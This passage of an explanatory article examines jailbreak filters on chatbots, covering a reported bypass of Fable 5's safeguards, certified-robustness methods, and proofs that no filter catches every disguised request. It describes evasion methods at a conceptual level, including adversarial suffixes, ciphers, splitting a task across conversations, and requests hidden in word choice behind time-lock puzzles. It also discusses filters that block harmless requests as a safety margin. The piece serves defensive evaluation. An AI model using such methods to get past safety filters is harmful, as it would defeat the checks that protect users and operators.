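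Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on the two models. According to Anthropic, officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the method had not exposed any ability that weaker models lacked. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company suspended access, then brought the models back with a new classifier that blocks the reported method "in over 99% of cases". That figure is for a fixed, known attack, and the filter that Lee and colleagues repaired did much worse against a new search for attacks.

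People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed another one soon after the launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. What a model is allowed to do can also change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, states that the new model will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, so some of what looked like a bypass in June may now be permitted.

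The same card reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. This is a narrower claim than finding no universal jailbreak, and the two claims may not cover the same attacks. Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but its classifiers are still set to block some harmless requests, to leave a margin for error. Independent evidence may also be getting scarcer, since eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The safeguards still matter as much as before, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says they are what allow the company to offer Fable to everyone.

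OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers, in which the model refuses harmful requests, classifiers check the traffic, and staff look for abuse afterwards. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read activations. It reports that the later GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the models' own refusals, so they don't show how many of the remaining requests a classifier would catch. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks, based on the company's offline tests and outside testing.

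Google also says that it places safety filters outside its models as an extra layer. It publishes separate safety reports for its most advanced models, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers severe risks, including weapons and hacking. The research paper by Kramár and colleagues is more specific about the classifiers, giving both miss rates and false alarm rates for the same probe.

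The three companies' headline figures measure different things (attacks found per hour of searching, refusals by the model, and misses on a prepared set of prompts), so readers can't use them to rank the companies' filters.

### Does raising the cost of an attack protect anyone?

Anthropic no longer presents its classifiers as a complete barrier. The Fable 5 announcement says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that the company aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

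Sharma and colleagues argue that partial protection could be very valuable because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs good instructions for all of them. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to 60% of the questions. If a beginner had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, the chance of getting one for all N steps would be 0.6^N, which is about 0.6% for ten steps and 1 in 27,000 for twenty.

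The argument depends heavily on the steps being independent. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every step, so someone who has one faces one obstacle instead of ten. Repeated attempts also weaken it. With three independent tries per step, the chance of success rises to 94% on each step and about 52% on all ten. But Sharma and colleagues point out that beginners often can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so they may not know when to stop trying. Many disguises also make the chatbot's answers less accurate.

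The effort needed to find a jailbreak is also a weaker barrier when attackers can share what they find. One person may spend 100 hours finding a jailbreak that others can copy in a minute. The protection lasts only if the operator notices and fixes the weakness before others use it, which is why Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days and searches it for new attacks. None of the bounty results measure how quickly such monitoring catches a careful attacker.

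There is good evidence that these classifiers stop most people who have little time or skill. Davies and colleagues note that Anthropic designed them with such people in mind. But Anthropic widened Fable 5's biology safeguards partly because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups, which could afford months of expert work.

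## What can a certificate guarantee about meaning?

A certificate is a proof that no modification in a defined set can change a filter's verdict. It covers every attack within that set, including those nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot do. But the set needs a mathematical definition, such as every vector within a certain distance or every text with up to three words replaced, and nobody has one for "every request that means the same thing". Existing certificates leave out most rewordings and include many inputs whose meaning has changed.

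### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Large classifiers are too complicated to analyse exactly, so researchers often certify them by randomized smoothing, which needs only the classifier's verdicts. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee and tested it on pictures. Applied to the embedding of the lock-picking request, the method works like this:

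1. Make many copies of the embedding and add separate Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
2. Run the original filter on every copy and adopt the majority verdict. This vote is a new, smoothed filter, and the certificate applies only to it.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower bound pA on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning verdict, and an upper bound pB on the probability of any other verdict.
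4. Calculate the radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre. The smoothed filter gives the same verdict to every embedding less than R away from the original.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and at least 95% of noisy copies get the verdict "block". With only two possible verdicts, pB is 5%, and the formula reduces to

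R = σΦ⁻¹(pA) = 0.1 × 1.645 ≈ 0.16

The proof works because moving an embedding also moves its cloud of noisy copies, and after a short move the old and new clouds still overlap. The worst possible filter has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even that filter still blocks at least 74% of the copies after a move of 0.1, and the share can fall to 50% only when the move reaches 0.16.

Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of c are √(2 − 2c) apart. A paraphrase with a similarity of 0.85 is therefore about 0.55 away, more than three times the radius. The smoothed filter may still block it, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no method can certify a larger radius from the same votes, because some filter with those votes would change its verdict just beyond R.

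More votes help very slowly. If all n copies get the same verdict, the lower bound on pA at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). With σ still at 0.1, this gives:

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on pA | Radius | Lowest similarity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.15 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.25 | 0.970 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.38 | 0.927 |
| 320 million | 99.999998% | 0.55 | 0.850 |

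With 1,000 votes, the radius can't exceed about 2.5σ, however robust the filter really is.

More noise raises this limit but makes the copies harder to classify. On the ImageNet picture collection, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 used noise with σ = 0.25. It classified about 67% of pictures correctly, and 49% were both classified correctly and certified at that radius. For a radius of 3, the best classifier used σ = 1, and the figures fell to 44% and 12%.

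Even with unlimited votes, a wide radius causes a problem, because two certified regions with opposite verdicts can't overlap. If a harmful request and a harmless one both have a radius of 0.55, their embeddings must be at least 1.1 apart, which means a similarity of about 0.4 or less. A question about picking a lock and one about fitting a lock are probably much more similar than that. In the earlier example about research grants, a sentence and its negation were only about 0.20 apart. If a certificate covers both a harmful request and its harmless negation, the filter gives them the same verdict and so gets one of them wrong.

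Smoothing adds nothing to a linear filter. The vote always agrees with the original filter, and the true radius is the margin, which a tester can calculate directly.

For other filters, the amount of computation depends on where the noise is added. Adding noise to an embedding takes little computation because the encoder runs only once. Cohen and colleagues added noise to the picture itself, so they had to run the whole network 100,000 times, which took 110 seconds per picture. For quick predictions they used 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close to call for 12% of pictures. A safety filter's operator would have to decide whether to block or pass such cases. Blocking them would cause false alarms, but passing them would give attackers a way through, since a change slightly smaller than R can force a close vote.

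### Certifying guard classifiers directly

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to certify safety classifiers themselves. They fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B to detect harmful text, then analysed only the last step, in which a linear classifier scores a vector that represents the whole text. They collected these vectors for 10,000 toxic texts, drew a box around them and calculated the lowest score anywhere in the box. Each coordinate affects the score separately, so the lowest score is always at a corner:

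z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Here wᵢ is the weight on coordinate i, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's lower and upper limits on that coordinate. If z_min is above the blocking threshold, the filter blocks everything in the box. The calculation takes a single pass through the coordinates.

Every box that Kezins and colleagues drew failed, whether it enclosed all the texts or just one cluster. A box can fail because of a corner that contains no texts. For example, with weights of 2 and −1 on two coordinates, harmful texts at (1, 0) and (3, 4) both score 2, but the empty corner of their box at (1, 4) scores −2. They reduced this problem by rotating their boxes to fit the data more closely.

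The single boxes would have failed anyway, because a box that contains a missed text can't pass, and some of the 10,000 toxic texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below every threshold in the study. Counting the missed texts would have revealed the same weakness.

The boxes matched the concept poorly in a separate test. Kezins and colleagues built them from 9,900 toxic texts and checked them against 100 new toxic texts and 100 harmless ones. Llama's box contained only 23% of the new toxic texts, so even a successful certificate would not have covered most toxic texts of this kind, even without rewording. GPT-2's box contained 83%, but also at least 44 of the harmless texts, so a certificate for that box would have required the filter to block those harmless texts too.

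They also fitted bell-shaped clouds to the toxic vectors and calculated what share of each cloud was above the threshold. They tried a balanced threshold and a strict one, low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a test set. The false alarms in this table follow from the precision and recall that they report:

| Classifier and threshold | Share of cloud above threshold | Toxic texts caught | Harmless texts blocked |
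|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 55% | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| BERT, strict | 100% | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
| GPT-2, balanced | 90% | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| GPT-2, strict | 98% | 100 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 80% | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

BERT's perfect result at the strict threshold came with a false alarm rate of 59%.

GPT-2 also ranks first on the cloud figures at the balanced thresholds, although its ROC-AUC was only 0.82, compared with 0.96 for BERT and 0.99 for Llama. BERT caught 86 of the 100 toxic texts, but only 55% of its cloud was above the threshold. Either the 10,000 texts used to fit the cloud were much harder to classify than the 100, or the bell shape fits them poorly. For Llama, the researchers had to use a simplified cloud that ignores correlations between coordinates. The percentages are exact for the clouds but may be far off for actual text.

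The analysis starts from the final vector, so it also can't show where the vector for a reworded request will be. If the Llama-based filter maps a disguised request to a vector outside the region, the certificate doesn't apply to that request.

### Certificates for added tokens, replaced words and flipped concepts

A certificate can also cover a set number of changes to the text itself. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies filters against added tokens, such as the gibberish suffixes that GCG finds. Its method, erase-and-check, removes up to d tokens from the end of a request, one at a time, and runs the filter on each shortened version as well as the full request. It blocks the request if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the versions checked is the harmful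 request without the suffix. So erase-and-check blocks the attack if the filter catches the harmful request on its own.

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on plain requests, which was 92% of 520 prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% of 120 prompts with a fine-tuned DistilBERT. This is an improvement, because suffixes of 20 tokens got every harmful prompt past the same DistilBERT filter when used alone. With up to 20 tokens erased, the false alarm rate was about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT.

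An attacker might also scatter the extra tokens throughout the request. Erase-and-check then has to try every combination of erased tokens, which means 60,460 versions of a 20-token request if it erases up to six. With DistilBERT, the average time per prompt rose from 0.01 seconds with no erasing to 4.59 seconds with up to four tokens erased and 28.11 seconds with up to six.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, certify classifiers against replaced words. They make 1,000 copies of a text, keep a random selection of the words in each copy, swap the rest for similar words, and take a majority vote. The idea is that an attacker who replaces d words affects only the copies that keep at least one of them. If the text has n words and each copy keeps s, the share of affected copies is

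Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. In a ten-word request with two words kept per copy, replacing two words affects 38% of the copies. If 95% of copies originally got the verdict "block", at least 57% still do, so the verdict can't change. Replacing three words affects 53%, which guarantees only 42%.

Using GPT-3.5 as the classifier, Wang and colleagues certified an average radius of 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for maths problems. Their method was about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier one that used a language model to fill in the missing words, but they didn't certify any safety filters.

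These radii are less secure than the formula suggests. Wang and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor they estimate from the vote itself, assuming the verdict on a copy doesn't depend on whether the copy keeps a replaced word. In the example with two replaced words, if 85% of copies originally agree, the strict bound guarantees 47% and gives no certificate, but their approximation gives 53% and a certificate. The proof also assumes that the swapped-in words don't depend on the words they replace, but the method looks up synonyms in a dictionary, which seems to require the original word. Finally, the radius applies to a shortened text containing only the words a language model ranks as most important, and an attacker's change could alter that ranking.

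Zhang and colleagues compared concept bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers on pictures. They also certified classifiers against flipped concepts. To do this, they flipped each concept at random with probability ρ, generated a picture from each new list of concepts, and took a vote among the classifier's predictions.

The same calculation would work for a text filter that randomly flips its own concept scores. Suppose ρ is 0.1, 95% of copies get the verdict "block", and an attacker flips the concept "wants to get in without a key". Before the attack, 90% of copies have the original value of that concept and 10% have the opposite value. In the worst case, "block" wins in all of the first group and half of the second. The attack swaps the sizes of the two groups, so the share that gets "block" falls to

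0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

This is still a majority, so the verdict holds for any single flip. Certifying two flips requires an original share above 99.4%, and certifying three requires one above 99.93%. Even 1,000 unanimous votes aren't enough to establish a share above 99.93% at 95% confidence.

All three certificates leave out some equivalent requests and include some with a different meaning. Here the original is "Give me instructions for picking a lock":

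| Certificate | Exact set covered | Equivalent request outside it | Different request inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added tokens | The original text, intact and in order, with up to d extra tokens | "Walk me through opening a lock with a pick" | "Give me instructions for picking a lock supplier" |
| Replaced words | Texts of the same length with up to d words replaced by any others | The same request, because it has nine words and the original has seven | "Give me instructions for fitting a lock" |
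| Flipped concepts | Lists of concept values that differ from the original in up to Δ places | A veiled request that makes the filter misread more than Δ concepts | A question about fitting a new lock, if that changes only one concept |

The guarantee also applies to the requests in the last column. If the filter blocks the original, erase-and-check must also block the question about choosing a lock supplier. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the original words for future work. Each of these certificates also treats a request as a single text. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses conversations, in which an attacker can spread a request over several messages.

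### Voting over paraphrases

A more direct approach is to use rewordings as the noise. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) does this to protect chatbots. A language model makes several altered copies of each request by correcting its spelling, changing its tense, substituting synonyms, translating it into French, summarising it, paraphrasing it or reformatting it. The chatbot answers every copy, another model classifies each answer as a refusal or not, and the system refuses the request if most of the answers are refusals.

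This can work in practice because many attacks depend on exact wording. Correcting the spelling removes much of a gibberish suffix, and a summary may drop the fictional story around a harmful request. Heavy rewriting can also spoil harmless requests, so Ji and colleagues trained a small network to choose the changes for each request. They report that in experiments their method resisted three kinds of attack better than earlier defences, but they do not provide a certificate for this result.

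Cohen and colleagues' proof for Gaussian noise doesn't apply when a language model writes the reworded copies of a request. The proof requires calculating how much two Gaussian distributions overlap, which depends only on the distance between their centres and on σ. Nobody knows how much a language model's copies of two requests overlap.

If someone did know, the proof would be simple. Let t be the share of one request's rewritten copies, weighted by probability, that doesn't overlap with the other's (the total variation distance). The share of copies the filter blocks can differ by at most t between the two requests. If the filter blocks 90% of the copies of the plain lock-picking request and t is 0.3 for some paraphrase, it blocks at least 60% of that paraphrase's copies, and the verdict stays the same. If t is 0.5, the guaranteed share falls to 40%. A veiled request about a stubborn door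 may have no copies in common with the plain request, in which case there is no guarantee.

The vote therefore supports only the narrower claim that most reworded copies this paraphraser writes for this request get the same verdict. An attacker can look for another wording whose copies usually pass the filter.

### Estimating a share instead of proving a limit

Other methods estimate how often a verdict changes without trying to guarantee that it never does. Levy and colleagues measure a classifier's probabilistic local robustness, the share of input changes within a given limit that leave the verdict the same.

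Their method, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), estimates this share. It makes up to 1,000 variants of an input and records the classifier's confidence in the runner-up label for each one. It then fits a bell curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates how often the runner-up would replace the original label.

Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with an exact calculation on small networks. In the six cases where the exact calculation finished, the two results were within one percentage point. In six others, the exact calculation was still running after 24 hours, whereas RoMA took at most about 15 minutes. But these networks were tiny compared with a guard model, and the bell curve often fits language models badly. The curve failed a statistical test for 18% of sentences with one version of the film review classifier mentioned earlier and for 25% with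 the other.

RoMA and randomized smoothing both sample variants of an input. Smoothing uses the sample to prove that a new classifier, the majority vote over variants, never changes its output within a radius. RoMA estimates a form of average-case robustness for the original classifier, which allows for some failures. This estimate is useful for accidental variation, such as the ordinary ways people phrase a question, but not against an attacker who needs only one failure.

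### Sets small enough to check, and disguises a program can undo

If the set of possible changes is small enough, a tester can check every one. Levy and colleagues did this for single-letter typos, where a normal distribution did not fit even after transformation. For both film review classifiers, the estimate from a sample was within 0.2 percentage points of the exact score.

If a filter gives every variant of a request the same verdict, checking them all also provides a certificate, at least when the filter always gives the same input the same score. "Give me instructions for picking a lock" has 33 letters, so replacing one letter with another gives 825 variants, which a small filter can process quickly. Replacing two letters gives 330,000 variants, and replacing three gives about 85 million. Some replacements change the meaning, as in "picking a sock".

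An operator can get a stronger guarantee for disguises that a program can reverse. Let N be a program that converts an input x to a standard form, for instance by decoding Base64 or replacing lookalike symbols with ordinary letters. If the operator runs the filter f only on N(x), any two inputs with the same standard form get the same verdict, f(N(x)). This holds for requests of any length and needs no sampling. The decoding step that Ahmed and colleagues added to their filter gives this guarantee for text it decodes correctly.

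The guarantee from a fixed program doesn't extend to encodings that the program can't decode, or to rewordings such as "Walk me through opening a lock with a pick", which has a different standard form from the original request. Broomfield and colleagues' defence instead uses a language model to rewrite each input as a plain instruction. This covers far more disguises but loses the guarantee, because the model may rewrite two equivalent requests differently.

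## Could any filter recognise every equivalent input?

A filter that rewrites each request in plain language before classifying it should catch more disguised requests as the rewriting improves. Several theoretical arguments imply that no filter can catch them all. These arguments rely on different assumptions about the filter's computing power, the information available to it and what the protected model can decode, and not all of these assumptions hold for deployed systems.

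### Judging a program by what it does

Chatbots often write programs, and an operator may want to block any program that would delete a user's files. For any program P that only does arithmetic, someone could write a second program that runs P and then deletes the files. The second program is harmful if P stops, but harmless if P runs forever, because it then never reaches the deletion. A filter that always judged the second program correctly would therefore reveal whether P ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every program.

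*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies a more general result, Rice's theorem, to filters. The theorem covers any question about a program's behaviour whose answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out what this implies for a model that can produce every possible text. A filter that blocks all forbidden texts and passes all others exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text is forbidden. If there is no such algorithm, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

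It is less clear that this applies to lock-picking instructions, which do harm through a human reader. The proof by Amer and colleagues covers a reader only if that reader can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory.

Real replies also have a maximum length, so a perfect filter exists in principle as a finite list of every possible text with the right verdict. Nobody could write the list, since there are about 10^143 strings of 100 characters using only letters and spaces. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that undecidability doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they say the long struggle to detect malware suggests the problem is still hard.

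### Encodings the filter doesn't know

The second argument in Glukhov and colleagues does apply to replies of limited length. It assumes that an encoded version of a forbidden reply is also forbidden if the user can decode it. It also assumes that the model can apply any reversible encoding the user describes, and that the filter receives only the reply, with no information about which encoding the user chose.

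Suppose the reply is a bread recipe. Some reversible encoding turns lock-picking instructions into exactly that recipe, so the filter can't rule out that the recipe is those instructions in disguise. The same is true of every other reply, so a filter that applies the premise strictly must either block everything or pass everything.

This proves that a filter can't rule out that a bread recipe encodes harmful instructions, but the recipe is very probably harmless. The user would already need to have the instructions to choose an encoding that pairs them with this recipe. Glukhov and colleagues expect attackers to use general ciphers instead. Most of these produce obvious nonsense, which a filter can detect without decoding it.

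### Harmful wholes built from harmless parts

A user can also divide a forbidden task into permitted ones and ask for each in a separate conversation. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. Their main example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its components, such as a function that encrypts a file, also have ordinary uses. Even if the filter judges every conversation correctly, the user can still assemble the forbidden program. None of the requests is equivalent to the forbidden one, so better recognition of meaning within a single conversation wouldn't help.

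The user has to know how to divide the task and combine the answers, which may be the difficult part. For example, a chatbot will supply every letter of the alphabet, but a user would already have to know the instructions to spell them out from those letters.

In the most extreme case that Glukhov and colleagues consider, the filter permits only two replies. A user could have the model work out a forbidden answer and reveal it one binary digit at a time, using one reply for 0 and the other for 1. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character answer would take 8,000 requests. The model would also have to work out the same answer every time, and a filter on requests could still detect what the user was asking for.

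### Hiding a request behind a long calculation

Filters usually have far less computing power than the models they guard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to construct harmful prompts that a weaker filter can't distinguish from innocent ones. The construction relies on a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time however many processors work on it.

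In the original version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes, so they can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The exponent is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 × 10 = 60, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to do all ten squarings. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings.

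The attacker uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt the harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits to any program without time to solve the puzzle. The attacker then hides these digits in ordinary text written by a language model. The model usually makes random choices as it writes, for instance between two equally likely words, but here the digits determine those choices. The result reads like an innocent prompt. The protected model recovers the digits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. If a much faster filter could recognise such prompts, it could also tell the puzzle from random digits, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzle is secure.

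The proof shows that a model with this weakness can exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary chatbot doesn't look for digits hidden in someone's choice of words. An attacker could put decoding instructions in the prompt, but then the filter could read them too. In the later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body may have to filter a model it can't inspect, so its filter should work for every possible model. This argument is good when a regulator doesn't trust a developer, but it matters less when a company filters its own model.

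The 2025 version also includes two proofs that apply even to filters with more computing power than the model. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, the attacker encrypts the request with a public key, and only the model can decrypt it. Both proofs assume a model built to cooperate with attackers.

All these proofs, except one special case of the shared key, rely on unproved assumptions that certain calculations are hard. Such assumptions can fail. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Ball and colleagues don't rely on that conjecture, but their puzzle is secure only if factoring large numbers is hard. RSA encryption is based on the same problem, and Recht's *Your Bank Account Remains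 Secure* (2026) dismisses recent rumours that someone has broken it. Other time-lock puzzles don't depend on factoring. But none of these puzzles would be secure if P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Whether P equals NP is still unknown, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

Ball and colleagues also ran a small experiment with simple ciphers in place of real puzzles. An older version of Llama Guard let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts as written and 88% after a letter-shift cipher. ShieldGemma 2B let through 79% and 92%. The filters probably hadn't learned to decode the cipher. It has only 25 possible shifts, and a very simple program can try them all, so these failures don't show that the filters lacked computing power.

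### What changes if the filter sees more

Each argument depends on what the filter can see and on what it does with text it can't read:

| Argument | Filter reads the request and reply together | Filter reads the model's activations | Filter blocks whatever it can't read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidable programs | Still applies | Still applies | The filter can avoid misses, but it blocks many harmless programs |
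| Unknown encodings | The proof doesn't apply, because the request may reveal the encoding | The proof doesn't apply | Stops obvious ciphers, but not encodings that look like ordinary text |
| Harmless parts | Still applies across separate conversations | Still applies across separate conversations | No effect |
| Time-lock puzzles in prompts | The proof doesn't apply if the reply is openly harmful | The proof doesn't apply | No effect, because the prompt reads normally |

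Reading the reply helps against the time-lock prompt because the model may answer the hidden request in plain language. Classifiers that judge the request and reply together already do this. Ball and colleagues have a separate proof for replies, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In that proof, the reply contains a puzzle, and the harm appears only after something in the outside world has spent far longer solving it. They note that filtering replies is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, as in plainly written lock-picking instructions. The proof is more relevant to harm that is hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

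A probe on the model's activations could remove the difference in computing power between the filter and the model. Once the model has solved the puzzle and started on the hidden request, its activations should contain information about that request, and the probe can read them with almost no extra computation. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires access to the model's internals and about as much computing power as the model uses. This goes further than their proofs, which show that outside filters fail only for some models. Even with access to internals, a filter may not be enough. In *Position* (2024), a revised version of their paper, Glukhov and colleagues argue that activations are at best a proxy for what a text means, and that a classifier reading them can still make mistakes or be vulnerable to attack. Someone who built a malicious model could presumably disguise its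 activations too.

Blocking unreadable text can cause many false alarms, as Granite Guardian's results with lookalike symbols showed. The strictest version permits only requests and replies on a list the operator approved in advance. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the model then works like a large lookup table, which removes most of the reason for having a chatbot.

With AI agents, an operator can sometimes avoid judging text at all. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions, such as deleting a file, if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. The monitor doesn't have to predict what a program will do, so undecidability isn't an obstacle. This doesn't help with lock-picking instructions, because the operator wants to block the text itself.

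### What a disguise costs the attacker

These arguments depend on the model decoding the hidden request without mistakes, but disguises often make its answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4, two disguises cut its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% respectively. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first disguise therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about 51%.

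An attacker who needs many correct steps would struggle with such large losses in performance. But Cunningham and colleagues took the gap between the two results as a warning that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce performance less. Zhu and colleagues have since found that some attacks on stronger models barely reduce it. Glukhov and colleagues also expect models that can run code to apply complicated encodings more reliably.

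A model's limits also narrow the filter's task, since the filter only has to recognise disguises that the model can decode well enough to give a useful answer.

### What the proofs leave open

The proofs show only that no filter can recognise every equivalent input if the attacker may use arbitrary programs, encodings unknown to a filter that checks only the model's replies, or puzzles that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. None of them gives a failure rate for a real filter.

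Amer and colleagues show that a filter can have a very low error rate in ordinary use even when the rule it enforces is undecidable. Some finite collection of texts covers 99.9% of what the model normally produces. A filter that passes only the permitted texts in this collection never misses a forbidden text, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Someone would still have to work out which texts in the collection are permitted.

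Low average error doesn't protect against people who choose their inputs to defeat the filter. If attackers account for a share α of uses, succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ

For example, if one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker and 20% of those attempts succeed, about two uses in every million produce forbidden output, however accurate the filter is on ordinary traffic. The proofs don't give a value for σ, which depends on the filter, the model and the attacker's resources, so people have to estimate it by testing.

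*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) reports one such test. Allowing filters more queries reduced the rate of harmful replies, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter tested. The test identified harmful replies by keywords, so some of the replies still counted as harmful may have been harmless ones containing those words.

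## What test would justify confidence in a deployed filter?

A test justifies confidence only in a claim it could have disproved. For example, testing a filter on a fixed set of paraphrases can't show how much harmful information a determined person could get from the chatbot in a week.

### Writing the claim down first

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent, and ideally which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. For the lock-picking ban, the claim could be: "A beginner with one account, $500 and 40 hours will get usable instructions for at most 2 of the 20 locks on our list, and the filter will block at most 1 in 1,000 harmless requests." A tester could disprove any part of this claim. The claim "The filter is robust to rewording" is much harder to disprove, because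 it doesn't specify an attacker, a budget or an acceptable number of failures.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines its attacker as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Evidence about this attacker doesn't apply to a well-funded group.

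The claim also has to cover what the filter should allow. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, people disagreed about whether the reported bypass was serious. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes the bypass as apparently giving researchers information useful for cyberattacks. Ma (2026) quotes a cybersecurity executive who had seen the research and said it wasn't geared towards offensive purposes. Anthropic said the bypass had reached only the filter's "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution.

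After restoring access, Anthropic published a list that sorts hacking-related requests into four groups. The classifiers should block requests to write malware or develop exploits, block many low-risk requests as a precaution, and generally allow ordinary work such as debugging. A tester can now check a bypass against the list. However, Fable 5 should refuse to find software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, so the correct verdict on a request can change when a competitor releases a better model.

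A claim about a filter should also specify the product it covers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends separate results for each major deployment, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers.

### Building the test set

For each forbidden request, testers need a plain version, several reworded or disguised versions, and harmless requests in the same styles. If they write a request for lock-picking instructions in a cipher, they should also write a question about the history of locks in the same cipher. The harmless requests show whether the filter is just blocking unusual text.

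Two checks can establish that the versions of a request are equivalent. First, people who haven't seen the filter's decisions judge whether each rewording is a request for the same thing. Then testers send every version to the protected model with the filters off and compare the answers. For ciphers, only the second check works. If a disguise ruins the answer, testers should report that case separately.

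The test should use requests that rewording can't make acceptable. "How do I pick a lock so that I can burgle a flat?" is a poor choice, because many operators would allow it without the last few words. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, published with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had two experts rate each of 180 technical requests about weapons and hacking. The experts judged whether the request made scientific sense, was harmful beyond ordinary legitimate uses, and could be made to sound harmless without changing its content. They partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and legitimate work overlap most, so Timm and colleagues also checked how the models responded to the plain requests. In those two fields, every model classified almost every request as harmful and didn't comply.

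Testers also need a rule that a prompt can't contain the harmful information it asks for. An attacker who pastes in lock-picking instructions and asks the chatbot to repeat them learns nothing new. Rando and colleagues make this point about harmful text in general.

### What a static test can establish

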